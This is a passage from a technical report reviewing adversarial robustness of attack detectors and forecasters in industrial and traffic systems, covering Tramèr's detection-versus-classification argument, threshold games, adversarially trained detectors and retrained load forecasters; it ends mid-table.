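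Suppose a classifier with a detector is reliable for an image $x$ up to distance $e$. This means that it accepts $x$ and classifies it correctly, and that it either rejects or correctly classifies every other image within $e$ of $x$. Tramèr uses it to build a classifier that never rejects anything:

1. Run the guarded classifier on the received image $\hat{x}$. If the detector accepts it, output the class.
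2. Otherwise, search within $e/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for any image that the detector accepts, and output the class of that image.

Now suppose an attacker has changed $x$ by at most $e/2$. The search cannot come up empty, because the original $x$ is within $e/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other accepted image $x'$ first, but then

$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{e}{2} + \frac{e}{2} = e.$$

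The guarded classifier's guarantee therefore covers $x'$, and because the detector accepts $x'$, the classifier labels it correctly. The same holds in step 1, where the received image is within $e$ of the original. A detector that is reliable up to $e$ thus gives a classifier that is reliable up to $e/2$. In the same way, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

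Tramèr also proves the converse. A classifier that is reliable up to $e/2$ can be turned into a detector that rejects any image with a differently classified image within $e/2$ of it. If an attacker moves $x$ by up to $e$ and the detector accepts the result, the point halfway between the two images is within $e/2$ of both. The classifier labels that point correctly because it is close enough to $x$, and the altered image must have the same label because the detector accepted it. However, the detector also rejects clean images on which the classifier was not reliable.

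The constructed classifier is too slow to use, because step 2 is a search that nobody knows how to do efficiently for neural networks. But it needs no more training data than the detector did, and Tramèr cites evidence that robust image classifiers are limited by data more than by computing time. He therefore argues that we should be as sceptical of a strong claim about detection as of the same claim about classification at half the distance.

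Tramèr applied this test to the published claims for 14 detectors. Twelve looked implausible because they implied a more robust classifier than any that existed at the time. One claim was that a CIFAR-10 detector had 75 per cent accuracy for changes of size 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75 per cent accuracy at size 1.45, where the best real one reached 30 per cent. Another claim was that a detector could withstand changes to handwritten digits larger than the average distance from one digit to the nearest image of a different digit.

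The 12 claims could still be true, since a designer might have made a breakthrough without noticing, but error is the likelier explanation because most of the designers had tried only fixed attacks. Passing the check is not evidence of robustness. The noise-based detector passed because its claim implied an accuracy of 66 per cent, below the best classifier's 79 per cent, yet Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced its detection rate to zero.

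Defences with mathematically proven guarantees give the best support for the factor of two. The best proven classifier had an accuracy of 39 per cent for changes of up to 4 brightness steps, and the best proven detector had 37 per cent for changes of up to 8.

### The argument for regression

Tramèr's proof covers classifiers, whose output is either right or wrong, while a demand forecast is always wrong by some amount. The extension to regression in this subsection, and its application to sensor data in the next, are this report's own reasoning and not published results. The extension makes four assumptions:

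- The detector accepts the clean input $x$.
- Every accepted input within $e$ of $x$ gives a prediction error of at most $t$.
- The attacker has changed $x$ by at most $e/2$.
- The distance obeys the triangle inequality, so a detour is never shorter than the direct route.

The operator searches within $e/2$ of the received input for any accepted input, and uses the prediction for that input. As before, the search must succeed because the clean input is in range, and any input it finds is within $e$ of the clean input. The error is therefore at most $t$.

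Suppose the distance is the largest change to any temperature, and temperatures that the detector accepts within 4 °C of the true ones never put the demand forecast off by more than 200 megawatts. An attacker raises the Zurich temperature from 20 °C to 22 °C, and the detector raises an alarm. The operator tries other values within 2 °C of the reported 22 °C, finds that the detector accepts 21 °C, and forecasts from that. This value is only 1 °C too high, so the error is at most 200 megawatts. If the detector raises false alarms on 5 per cent of clean inputs, the guarantee may fail for those inputs.

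The converse also carries over, but with a larger error. Suppose a predictor's error stays within $t$ when its input changes by up to $e/2$. The operator calculates the range of predictions for all inputs within $e/2$ of the received one, raises an alarm if the range is wider than $2t$, and otherwise uses the middle of the range. Clean data never set off this alarm. If an input changed by up to $e$ is accepted, the prediction at the point halfway between the original and received inputs is within $t$ of both the truth and the middle of the range, so the error is at most $2t$.

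For many plants, the search would not be slow. If the detector consists of linear regressions with thresholds, finding accepted readings within $e/2$ is a linear programme. The construction is then a practical recovery method, in which the system replaces suspect readings with nearby ones that the detector accepts.

We can therefore check a claim about a detector against what is known about forecasters. In the load-forecasting study of Chen, Tan and Zhang, temperature changes of up to 2.2 °C raised the forecast error from under 2 per cent to at least 9 per cent. Suppose a vendor claims that a detector keeps the error on accepted data below 3 per cent for changes of up to 4.4 °C. If that is true, there is also a forecaster that keeps its error below 3 per cent for changes of up to 2.2 °C without rejecting any data. Such a forecaster may exist, since nobody had hardened the networks in that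 study, but the vendor's claim needs evidence as strong as we would require for the claim that one exists.

### How sensor data differ

In a plant, the attacker often controls only a few sensors. The number of altered sensors also obeys the triangle inequality, so the argument still holds. A detector that is reliable against two altered sensors gives a predictor that is reliable against one, but a detector that is reliable against only one guarantees no robustness for the predictor, because half of one rounds down to zero. Detection is easier than correct prediction in that case. For example, with two thermometers in the same room, an operator can see that one is wrong but needs a third to tell which.

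The argument can also fail completely. Suppose an intruder has taken over one local controller, but the operator doesn't know which. The false readings come from controller A, but the search may find accepted data by altering the sensors of controller B. The accepted data then differ from the true readings at both controllers, and a detector's reliability against one compromised controller doesn't guarantee its reliability against two. Tramèr points out that the argument has a similar gap for attackers who place a patch on an image, because the usual measure of a patch's size does not obey the triangle inequality.

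The argument still holds when readings are physically linked, because it applies to detectors regardless of what they check. But the links make its conclusion less surprising. A robust image classifier would be a breakthrough, whereas a plant with several gauges on one pipe can often estimate the pressure well without relying on any single gauge. A strong detection claim is therefore less suspicious for a plant with many redundant sensors than for an image classifier.

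A detector has more time to be right than a predictor. If a tank fills slowly, a detector can raise the alarm in the fourth hour of an attack and still prevent most of the damage, whereas a predictor has to be right every hour from the first. The earlier argument still applies if the whole sequence of readings counts as one input, but only once the sequence is complete. The detector loses this advantage when the system receives all its data before acting, as with a day-ahead weather forecast, or when a single wrong decision causes the harm.

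The last difference makes the defender's task harder. An attacker who alters images has to keep the changes small so that people don't notice them, but a plant attacker may have to get past only the detector. In the argument, $e$ is then unlimited, and so is $e/2$. Suppose a detector could keep the forecast error below $t$ whatever the attacker wrote into the temperature channels. The operator could then ignore the received temperatures, insert any values that the detector accepts, and still have an error below $t$. Such a detector can exist only if the forecast hardly depends on the temperatures. An attacker who controls every input can replay genuine data from another day. No detector that receives only these inputs can reject the replay without also rejecting the same data on the day they were recorded.

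Tramèr's definition also counts every rejected attack as a success for the defence. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) instead penalises rejection, and the penalty can depend on how much the input was changed. This suits a plant better, because a controller still needs a value after the alarm. If recovery has to use the same compromised data, the operator still faces the harder problem of predicting correctly on adversarial inputs.

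### Adaptive tests in 2025 and 2026

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes the field as a continuing cycle in which researchers propose defences and adaptive attacks then break them. Designers now often test their own defences with such attacks. For example, the attack in *USAD* (2026) maximises the classifier's loss minus the detection statistic, and *GraphRectify* (2026) also uses attacks that target the classifier and detector together.

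In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) built a detector on the observation that an attack often causes a sudden jump at a few layers of the classifier. The detector tries to reconstruct the earlier layers from the last one, and also checks how stable the output is when the image changes slightly. On CIFAR-10, it separated clean images from those of AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, almost perfectly. When the attack also targeted the detector, the defence withstood it on only 21 to 23 per cent of images at a 5 per cent false alarm rate. In a different adaptive test with the same limit on pixel changes, four older detectors withstood no attacks, and a fifth, which had also been nearly perfect against ordinary attacks, withstood 14 per cent.

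With a classifier hardened by training on attacked images, the same detector withstood 93 per cent of attacks. This figure covers only images that the classifier got right before the attack, and does not account for false alarms. If the hardened classifier is right on 85 per cent of clean images, the overall figure is between 74 and 80 per cent for changes of up to 8 brightness steps. The best classifier that Tramèr cites reached about 79 per cent for changes half that size, so the result would be good but not implausible. Yun and colleagues note that stronger attacks have yet to be tried.

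A detector can also look for an attack in a series of queries. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that an adaptive attacker could evade such a detector only by adding a lot of noise to the image. That counts as a success in image recognition because people can see the noise, but it would not necessarily stop an attacker whose false readings go only to a computer. The method also cannot detect an attacker who needs no queries.

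In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (November 2026) attacked four standard detectors on three image datasets, aiming each attack at the specific detector. Between 97 and 100 per cent of the attacks got through. The researchers then trained a second network, the verifier, on attacks aimed at both it and the classifier. The system rejects an image if the verifier assigns too low a probability to the classifier's answer. At a false-alarm rate of about 5 per cent, 51 to 57 per cent of attacks got through when they limited the change to each pixel, as in training. Up to 96 per cent of attacks got through when they limited the total size of the change instead.

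The verifier's design fits Tramèr's argument well. The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier and learns to recover the correct class of attacked images, so it is a hardened classifier. In a test without this training on attacks, 99.8 per cent of attacks got through. The most resistant detector in the comparison therefore got its resistance by learning to predict correctly on manipulated inputs, which detection was supposed to avoid.

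## Can a detector be set or trained against an attacker who adapts to it?

If attackers adapt to the detector, the operator can work out the best attack against each possible detector in advance and choose the detector that limits the damage most. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player, here the defender, commits to a choice and the other sees it and responds. A defence that works in this game does not depend on secrecy, because the attacker is assumed to know the detector.

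### Setting thresholds against the best undetected attack

Ghafouri and colleagues applied the idea to the chemical plant whose detectors they had attacked. The defender sets a threshold for each sensor, and the attacker then distorts a critical reading as far as those thresholds allow. The defender solves

$$\min_{\tau} \max_{s} D_s(\tau) \quad \text{subject to} \quad FA(\tau) \le FA(\bar{\tau}) + \gamma.$$

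Here $D_s(\tau)$ is the total distortion that the best undetected attack causes in critical sensor $s$ over a test period, and $FA(\tau)$ is the total number of false alarms across all sensors. The baseline thresholds $\bar{\tau}$ are the ones an engineer would set without considering attackers, and $\gamma$ is the number of extra false alarms the operator will accept.

The algorithm moves false alarms to where they buy the most protection:

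1. Start from the baseline and compute the best undetected attack on each critical sensor.
2. Slightly lower the threshold of the sensor that the attacker can distort most.
3. Count the extra false alarms, and raise the threshold of the sensor that the attacker can distort least until it gives up the same number.
4. Compute the attacks again, and repeat until the largest distortion stops falling.

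The baseline's target was an average of one hour between false alarms. In the first round, the algorithm lowered the threshold for the stripper level and raised the one for the reactor temperature. By the end, the best attack did much less damage, and the total number of false alarms had not risen. Ghafouri and colleagues plot the reduction in damage but give no number for it.

An invented example shows what limits the gain. Two sensors each have a threshold of 1 and eight false alarms a week. Without being detected, an attacker can distort the first sensor by up to four times its threshold and the second by up to its threshold. Lowering a threshold by 0.2 doubles that sensor's false alarms, and raising it by 0.2 halves them.

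| Threshold 1 | False alarms 1 | Threshold 2 | False alarms 2 | Largest distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 8 | 1.00 | 8 | 4.0 |
| 0.91 | 11 | 1.14 | 5 | 3.6 |
| 0.84 | 14 | 1.40 | 2 | 3.4 |
| 0.82 | 15 | 1.60 | 1 | 3.3 |

The defender can shift only eight false alarms from the second sensor to the first, so the first threshold cannot fall below 0.8 and the distortion stays above 3.2. In a plant with many sensors that attackers can barely distort, the defender can shift more.

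Thresholds also affect only distortion that changes a residual. As described earlier, an attacker who controls six well-chosen sensors on this plant could shift the critical readings without changing any residual, so no choice of thresholds would stop the attack.

The method does not guarantee the best thresholds, because it stops when small exchanges no longer help, even though changing several thresholds at once might. It also relies on finding the attacker's best response in every round. With neural networks, the search may miss the worst attack, and the operator would then set the thresholds against too weak an attack. Ghafouri and colleagues report tuned thresholds only for linear detectors. Their test of those detectors was demanding, because the attacker knew the new thresholds and recomputed the attack.

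### Drawing the threshold at random

An attacker who knows a detector's fixed threshold knows exactly how far an attack can go without raising an alarm. In *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks*, the defender instead draws a threshold at random for each period. The attacker knows the possible thresholds and can work out their probabilities, but does not know which one is in use.

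Suppose false alarms cost the operator 10 per period at a low threshold and 2 at a high one. The worst undetected attack causes 10 in damage at the low threshold and 40 at the high one. An attack that triggers the alarm causes no damage. The table gives the operator's total cost.

| | Small attack, passes both thresholds | Large attack, passes only the high threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 0 = 10 |
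| High threshold | 2 + 10 = 12 | 2 + 40 = 42 |

If the operator always uses the low threshold, the attacker chooses the small attack and the total loss is 20. If the operator always uses the high threshold, the total loss is 42. If the operator instead uses the high threshold in a randomly chosen quarter of periods, the large attack succeeds a quarter of the time, so its average damage is 10, the same as for the small attack. False alarms add an average loss of 8, for a total of 18. Randomising keeps the average damage the same as under the low threshold but reduces the loss from false alarms.

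It does not always pay. Let $T_i$ be the average time between false alarms at the $i$-th of $m$ thresholds, in rising order, and $c$ the cost factor for false alarms. The paper proves that an equilibrium with a random threshold exists exactly when

$$\frac{c}{T_{m-1}} \le \frac{c}{T_m} + \sum_j \pi_j I_m^{(j)}.$$

The sum is the expected damage at the highest threshold. It runs over the possible kinds of attacker because the defender does not know what the attacker wants. Kind $j$ has probability $\pi_j$ and can do damage $I_m^{(j)}$, and one kind can be "no attacker". If the condition fails, the defender should always use the highest threshold. In the example, if attacks occur in a share $\pi$ of periods, the condition is $10 \le 2 + 40\pi$, so randomising helps only when attackers are active in at least a fifth of periods. Few operators face attacks that often, though randomising would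 help at a lower attack rate if attacks did far more damage.

The paper applies the method to a simulated system of four water tanks, with half-second time steps. The defender chooses from six thresholds, and each attacker targets the water level in one tank. The table shows the percentage of the time the defender should use each threshold.

| Average steps between false alarms | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
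|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four tanks equally likely targets | 0 | 0 | 25 | 15 | 10 | 50 |
| Tanks 1 and 2 the likely targets | 0 | 33 | 17 | 10 | 7 | 33 |

Attacks on tanks 1 and 2 do more damage, so it is worth using a lower threshold some of the time. The first plan gives one false alarm every 3,750 steps, or about every half hour. A fixed threshold that limited the attacker to the same expected damage would give one every 1,000 steps.

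These results assume that the attacker gains nothing once the alarm goes off, which the paper calls a strong assumption that mostly favours the defender. If the large attack in the invented example did damage of 15 before the operator could stop it, the attacker would prefer it whatever the probabilities, and the operator would do best to always keep the low threshold. The traffic-signal study described earlier found this pattern.

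The defence also depends on the attacker finishing within one period and not learning which threshold was drawn. The paper argues that the plant's measurements do not reveal the threshold. An attacker who could read the alarm log might still guess it, because a low threshold gives more false alarms.

### Training an attacker and a detector against each other

In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing*, Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka (2026) trained the whole detector, not only its threshold, against attackers who were learning to evade it.

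Their subject is navigation apps, which estimate traffic partly from drivers' phones. The danger is real, since a cart full of phones moving slowly along a street has made Google Maps report a traffic jam. In the simulation, the true travel time on road segment $e$ is

$$W_e = f_e\left(1 + b_e\,(n_e/c_e)^{p_e}\right),$$

where $f_e$ is the time on an empty road, $n_e$ the number of vehicles, $c_e$ the capacity, and $b_e$ and $p_e$ are constants that control how quickly congestion slows the traffic. The attacker adds a false delay to any segments, and drivers, who tend to choose whatever route looks fastest, take worse ones. The attacker sees the whole network, including every vehicle's position and destination. The size of the delays has no fixed limit, because the risk of detection is supposed to restrain the attacker.

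The detector's only input is the reported travel times of the last few steps. Anomalies in these times come from both the false delays and the real congestion that diverted drivers cause elsewhere.

If $N_t$ vehicles are still on their way at step $t$, the two sides receive the rewards

$$r_{\text{attacker}} = N_t, \qquad r_{\text{defender}} = -N_t - C_f F_t,$$

where $F_t$ is 1 if the detector raises a false alarm and 0 otherwise, and $C_f$ is the cost of a false alarm. Added up over a run, $N_t$ gives the total travel time, which the attacker wants to raise and the defender to lower.

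Both sides learn by reinforcement learning, in which a neural network tries out actions and gradually favours those that bring more reward. The training alternates between them:

1. Start with an attacker who does nothing and a detector that never raises an alarm.
2. Calculate the equilibrium among the attackers and detectors collected so far. This is a set of probabilities for using each of them from which neither side gains by departing.
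3. Train a new attacker against the equilibrium mixture of detectors, and then a new detector against the mixture of attackers.
4. Add both to the collection and return to step 2.

Training against a mixture of attackers matters because a detector trained only against the latest one might stop detecting earlier ones. Eghtesad and colleagues ran ten rounds, with 5 million simulation steps for each new attacker and 2 million for each new detector.

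If every new player were a perfect response to its opponents, the process would end in a true equilibrium. The defender would then be guaranteed that no attack the model allows, including one that never came up in training, could raise the expected travel time above the equilibrium value.

The tests used three road networks, two of them random grids and the third a standard model of Sioux Falls, South Dakota. They compared the trained attacker with two simpler ones. One spreads a fixed total delay over the roads in proportion to the vehicles about to use them, and the other adds random delays in one district. The tests also compared the trained detector with one that fits a normal distribution to attack-free travel times and raises an alarm when recent times are too improbable under that distribution.

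| Network | Junctions | Road segments | Attacker's gain over the best baseline | Detector's gain over the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid | 6 | 16 | 19% | 4% |
| Larger grid | 20 | 55 | 11% | 34% |
| Sioux Falls | 24 | 76 | 22% | 14% |

All the differences were statistically significant over 64 simulated runs ($p = 0.0002$), so they are unlikely to be due to chance variation between runs. However, this test does not show how much the results would vary if the whole training were repeated. Given the attacker's gains, a designer who tried only the simpler attacks would have underestimated the danger on all three networks.

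The paper is inconsistent about how much congestion remains with the detector in place. According to the results section, the detector limits deviations in total travel time "by" 35, 24 and 38 per cent on the three networks, but the conclusion has "to" 34 per cent. The comparison in the results section is with normal traffic, so an attacker may still be able to increase total travel time by those percentages despite the detector. The conclusion may also contain an error, because its 34 per cent matches the detector's gain on the larger grid, and its 22 per cent improvement over the baselines matches the attacker's gain in Sioux Falls.

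Several of the game's assumptions favour the detector. A correct alarm ends the attack, and drivers receive true travel times from then on. Eghtesad and colleagues suggest that a real operator would block untrusted data or fall back on historical averages and trusted sensors. Drivers would then get poorer directions, which the game does not account for.

The experiments also penalised false alarms very lightly, setting $C_f$ to 1, which by the formula equals the penalty for one vehicle spending one more time step on the road. Eghtesad and colleagues do not report how often the detector raised false alarms. They expect the detector to learn to ignore ordinary congestion from accidents or large events, but the number of vehicles on each route varied by only 0.05 per cent between runs, so it had almost no unusual traffic to learn from.

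The proof that the alternating process reaches an equilibrium requires exact best responses, but the learned responses are only approximate because training can miss the best attack. Eghtesad and colleagues observed that the process settled within a few rounds, which is encouraging, but both sides used the same learning method and could have shared its weaknesses. The trained attacker could only lengthen travel times, so the detector was never exposed to an attacker who hides a real traffic jam.

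This detector at least faced attackers who had adapted to it. A stronger test would freeze the final detector and then train new attackers against it with other search methods. If none of them did better than the equilibrium attacker, the guarantee would be much more believable.

### Training on attacks that a program generates

A simpler approach is to generate many attacks, label them and train a detector to recognise them. Jia and colleagues tried this defence after attacking the detector and rule checker of a water plant. They trained two classifiers, a small neural network and a random forest (which takes a vote among many decision trees), on data that was half original and half altered with the noise they had designed to fool the first detector.

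The table shows accuracy on SWaT, with the neural network's score first and the random forest's second. An accuracy of 0.50 is no better than guessing.

| Noise in training | Tested on 1%, sensors | Tested on 10%, sensors | Tested on 1%, all signals | Tested on 10%, all signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, sensors | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.78 / 0.99 | 0.96 / 0.99 |
| 10%, sensors | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.54 / 0.50 | 0.64 / 0.99 |
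| 1%, all signals | 0.50 / 0.52 | 0.50 / 0.56 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| 10%, all signals | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.94 | 1.00 / 0.98 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

Both classifiers recognised the kind of noise they had trained on almost perfectly, but often failed completely on another kind. Jia and colleagues conclude that such a defence is hard to build without details of the attack. Their results are a little more encouraging, because the random forest trained on the faintest noise reached 0.99 on every kind, and on the second plant, WADI, the random forest did so whichever noise it had trained on. An operator using this approach should evidently train on the weakest attacks first.

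However, the attacker knew nothing of the new classifiers and computed this noise from the gradients of the original detector. The classifiers' near-perfect scores on 1 per cent noise may mean that they learned some regular trace that this method of attack leaves behind, much as the image detector relied on slightly bright edge pixels. An attacker who knew about the classifiers could try to remove the trace.

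*Developing a Strong CPS Defender* (Hu, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) turns the approach into a continuing contest called Evo-Defender. The attacking program first learns to predict how a manipulation will affect the plant. It then searches for promising manipulations, launches one and lets the plant run. If the detector misses the attack or raises a false alarm, the program saves the data for retraining, and the next round begins.

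Repeated retraining can make a neural network forget what it learned earlier. Evo-Defender therefore keeps a small set of typical old examples, penalises the network for doing much better on one class than on the other, and resets neurons that have stopped contributing. On the Tennessee Eastman process, it needed 68 recorded runs to reach its target, compared with 224 without these three measures.

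Hu and colleagues tested Evo-Defender on that simulated plant and on a real robot arm that stacks six plastic blocks into a pyramid. They compared it with three detectors that predict the next readings with a neural network and raise an alarm when the error is large. The table gives the results on attacks that Evo-Defender was not trained on.

| Detector | Chemical plant, attacks detected | Chemical plant, runs with false alarms | Robot arm, attacks detected | Robot arm, runs with false alarms |
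|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo-Defender | 89 of 103 | 7 | 38 of 44 | 0 |
| Convolutional network | 103 of 103 | 38 | 8 of 44 | 0 |
| Gated recurrent network | 103 of 103 | 36 | 5 of 44 | 0 |
| LSTM recurrent network | 103 of 103 | 36 | 14 of 44 | 0 |

In their abstract, Hu and colleagues report that Evo-Defender performs up to 2.7 times better than the best existing methods. That figure comes from the robot arm, where most signals are either on or off and an attack may change only a few of them, so the prediction error stays small. On the chemical plant, Evo-Defender missed 14 attacks. The older detectors caught every attack but raised false alarms in more than a third of the runs. Hu and colleagues had added harmless sensor drift to the data, and Evo-Defender had learned to ignore it. The older detectors might have raised fewer false alarms at a higher threshold, so comparing the detectors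 at one threshold each does not show which design is better for that plant.

The attacker in this method does not try to evade the detector. The search scores a manipulation by how much its predicted effects differ from those of earlier attacks and by how close it brings critical sensors to their safety limits, but not by how likely it is to raise an alarm. The detector's mistakes determine only which data it trains on next. This is a good way to collect varied attacks, but the traffic game puts much more pressure on a detector because its attackers lose their reward when they are caught.

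The test attacks came from the same kind of search, run without a detector in place. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that these attacks may not cover everything an intelligent attacker would try. The 14 missed attacks on the chemical plant are more worrying because nobody had designed them to evade detection. An attacker with a copy of the detector could search for more like them.

### A detector that watches for attempts to fool the first

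Another proposal leaves the first detector unchanged and adds a second one that looks for inputs crafted to fool the first. In *Analysis of Transferable Adversarial Evasion Attack Detection in IoT and Industrial ADS*, Meskini, Alcaraz and colleagues compared several such second detectors on records from electric-vehicle charging stations and on sensor data from a model clean room.

The first line was six anomaly detectors, all classifiers. The attacker had the training data but not the detectors, and so used the learn-and-attack method with a substitute network. Many of these manipulations also fooled the real detectors. On the charging data, the share of anomalies that one tree-based detector caught fell from 92 per cent to 69 per cent under a moderate manipulation and to 51 per cent under the strongest.

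Some of the guards round or smooth the readings and check whether the first detector's output changes, because a finely tuned manipulation should lose its effect when the readings become coarser. These guards did badly on the charging data, with F1 scores between 0.08 and 0.52. In the clean room, their scores ranged from 0 to 0.79, depending on the guard and the detector it was protecting. Guards trained only on unmanipulated data also performed poorly.

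The best detectors were classifiers trained on manipulated examples from two attack methods. They also recognised other methods and ran in less than a tenth of a millisecond. But all four methods in the study work in much the same way, by following the substitute network's gradients in small steps, so recognising one after training on another is an easy test.

The attacker in this study did not know how the detection system worked inside, and aimed only at the first detector. Meskini and colleagues therefore show that a guard can catch attackers who are unaware of it. Against an attacker who knows about the guard, the two detectors amount to one detector with two conditions:

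$$\max_a \mathcal{J}(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f_1(a) \le \tau_1 \;\text{ and }\; f_2(a) \le \tau_2.$$

Here $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the detection statistics of the first detector and its guard. As with running a linear and a neural detector side by side, the second condition can only restrict the attacker further, but it adds false alarms. If each detector independently raises false alarms on 1 per cent of clean data, the pair raises them on almost 2 per cent. If an operator raises the first threshold to bring the rate back to 1 per cent, the pair may allow more damage than the first detector did alone. A fair test compares the pair with a single detector that has the same false-alarm rate, and lets the attacker target both detectors in the pair.

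One such test exists in image recognition, where about half of the attacks aimed at both networks got past Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier, a guard of this kind. A guard for sensor data would need the same test, with new attacks on the guard and predictor together after every round of training, much as in the traffic game.

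## Can a predictor be trained to lose less to attacks its detector misses?

The defences in the previous section all changed the detector. An operator can also keep the detector and retrain the predictor, so that the false data the detector misses do less harm. Ordinary adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked inputs, assumes a fixed limit on the size of an attack. When there is a detector, its alarm threshold can serve as that limit.

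### Training against undetected attacks

Anand and Pappas treat the problem as a Stackelberg game, like those over thresholds, but here the defender commits to a forecaster. Let $y$ be the past readings, $y^+$ the true demand over the next 12 hours and $a$ the attacker's change. The defender looks for the forecaster $f$ that solves

$$\min_f \max_{a \in \mathcal{S}^\alpha} \; \text{average of } \lVert f(y + a) - y^+ \rVert^2,$$

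where $\mathcal{S}^\alpha$ is the set of attacks that leave the alarm rate at the usual false alarm rate $\alpha$.

Their forecaster, Spacetime, is a learned state-space model. An encoder reads the past 84 hours, and a decoder then produces the forecast hour by hour, using its own predictions as further inputs. The training goes as follows:

1. Train the forecaster on clean data.
2. Pick 1,000 stretches of the training data, about 3 per cent of the total.
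3. Search for an attack on each stretch. Every step changes the readings slightly in the direction that raises the forecast error fastest, and the search stops just before the detection statistic passes the threshold.
4. Train the forecaster further on the attacked readings, with the true demand as the correct answer, and return to step 2.

The search in step 3 can find an attack much weaker than the worst one in the formula, because it stops as soon as it reaches the threshold. Suppose a forecast equals $0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$ and the detector raises an alarm when the two readings differ by more than 0.5. The fastest way to raise the forecast is to change $x_1$ nine times as much as $x_2$. A search that does this stops when the forecast has moved by about 0.5, although raising both readings equally would move it without limit and without an alarm. Training on the weaker attacks may therefore do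 nothing to protect the forecaster against the stronger ones.

### The electricity experiment

Anand and Pappas used hourly data from 2012 to 2014 for one of 321 electricity customers. The original forecaster's average error on clean data was 6.5 per cent. They retrained it in three ways. The first used the reconstruction detector described earlier, which gives four or five false alarms a month. The second used a detector that tests the forecast error and gives only two or three false alarms a year. The third was ordinary adversarial training, with a fixed limit on attack size and no detector.

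The table gives mean absolute errors in kilowatts, measured on 50 stretches of data from across a year. The size of an attack is its Euclidean norm over the 84 readings. An attack of size 634, if spread evenly, would change every reading by about 69 kilowatts.

| Forecaster | Clean error | Size of attack | Error under attack | Error per unit of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.18 | not given | not given | not given |
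| Retrained with reconstruction detector | 46.36 | 634.49 | 224.86 | 0.35 |
| Retrained with forecast-error detector | 46.20 | 236.09 | 107.87 | 0.46 |
| Retrained with fixed limit | 46.35 | 397.04 | 153.91 | 0.39 |

Retraining reduced the forecaster's error on clean data by about 4 per cent, which Anand and Pappas attribute to less overfitting. These figures don't show whether it also made the forecaster more resistant to attacks, because they don't include the original forecaster's error under attack.

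Anand and Pappas prefer the reconstruction detector because each unit of attack causes less error with it. But an operator scheduling generators is affected by the total error, which was twice as large with the reconstruction detector as with the forecast-error detector. This is because the attacker could use 2.7 times as many units without being detected. Urbina and colleagues compare detectors by the undetected damage at a given false alarm rate, and the forecast-error detector had both less undetected damage and far fewer false alarms.

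Even the lower error per unit is doubtful. The error under attack includes the roughly 46 kilowatts that the forecaster gets wrong without any attack, and dividing this by the size of a small attack inflates the ratio. Subtracting this clean error first reverses the order, giving an added error per unit of 0.28 with the reconstruction detector, 0.27 with the fixed limit and 0.26 with the forecast-error detector. The same problem affects the headline result, a 10 per cent improvement over ordinary adversarial training (0.35 against 0.39), while the total error under attack was 46 per cent higher.

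The low total for the forecast-error detector probably reflects the detector's threshold more than the training. In the published attack algorithm, this detector measures the distance between the forecast and its target, and the threshold is 400. If the target is the true demand over 12 hours, the mean absolute error of an undetected attack cannot exceed $400/\sqrt{12}$, or about 115 kilowatts. The measured value, 107.87, is close to that limit.

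A real operator could not run this check in time, because the demand for the next 12 hours is still unknown when the forecast arrives. The attacker may also falsify the demand readings as they come in. The reconstruction detector can test its inputs before anyone acts on the forecast. This timing is a better argument for the detector than the error per unit, though it does not reduce the harm from an error of 225 kilowatts.

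### Traffic, river flow and births

For three other datasets, Anand and Pappas report the error under attack before and after retraining, using the reconstruction detector. They used the same attack size for both forecasters.

| Data | Clean error, before → after | Error under attack, before → after | Error added by the attack, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco traffic | 0.01206 → 0.01274 | 0.06922 → 0.06549 | 0.0572 → 0.0528 |
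| River flow | 10.62 → 7.35 | 12.06 → 10.10 | 1.44 → 2.75 |
| US births | 379.1 → 366.1 | 380.3 → 367.2 | 1.2 → 1.1 |

After retraining, the error under attack fell by 5 per cent for traffic, 16 per cent for river flow and 3 per cent for births. Only the traffic result looks like a gain in resistance. For traffic, the attack still multiplied the error by five, and the clean error rose by almost 6 per cent.

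For river flow, the improvement came from better accuracy on clean data, where the error fell by 31 per cent, but the error that the attack added nearly doubled. For births, the attack had little effect to begin with, and the whole improvement matches the drop in clean error. Further training on clean data might have achieved as much in both cases, but Anand and Pappas did not test this.

### Instability and the forecast horizon

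A forecaster that feeds its own predictions back in can also magnify a false reading from one hour to the next. To analyse this, Anand and Pappas simplify Spacetime to a linear model with one encoder layer and one decoder layer. The forecast is then $Hu$, where $u$ is the list of past readings and $H$ a matrix. If the attacker adds a change of norm at most 1, the largest possible change in the forecast is $\sigma_{\max}(H)$, the greatest factor by which $H$ stretches any vector. The entries of $H$ have the form

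$$H_{ij} = \bar{C}\,(\bar{A} + \bar{B}\bar{K})^i\, v_j.$$

Here $v_j$ is the effect of reading $j$ on the decoder's internal state when forecasting begins. The matrix $\bar{A} + \bar{B}\bar{K}$ moves that state forward by one hour, including the feedback from the decoder's own prediction, and $\bar{C}$ turns the state into a forecast. If $\bar{A} + \bar{B}\bar{K}$ has an eigenvalue larger than 1 in magnitude, its powers grow exponentially, and so can the error as the forecast reaches further ahead. If the encoder, or the decoder without its feedback, is unstable, the error caused by a reading can also grow exponentially with how far back that reading is.

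The simplest example is a forecaster that multiplies the latest reading by a fixed number $g$ for every hour ahead. If an attacker raises that reading by 1, the forecast for $i$ hours ahead is off by $g^i$.

| $g$ | Error after 1 hour | After 6 hours | After 12 hours | After 24 hours | $\sigma_{\max}(H)$ for a 12-hour forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
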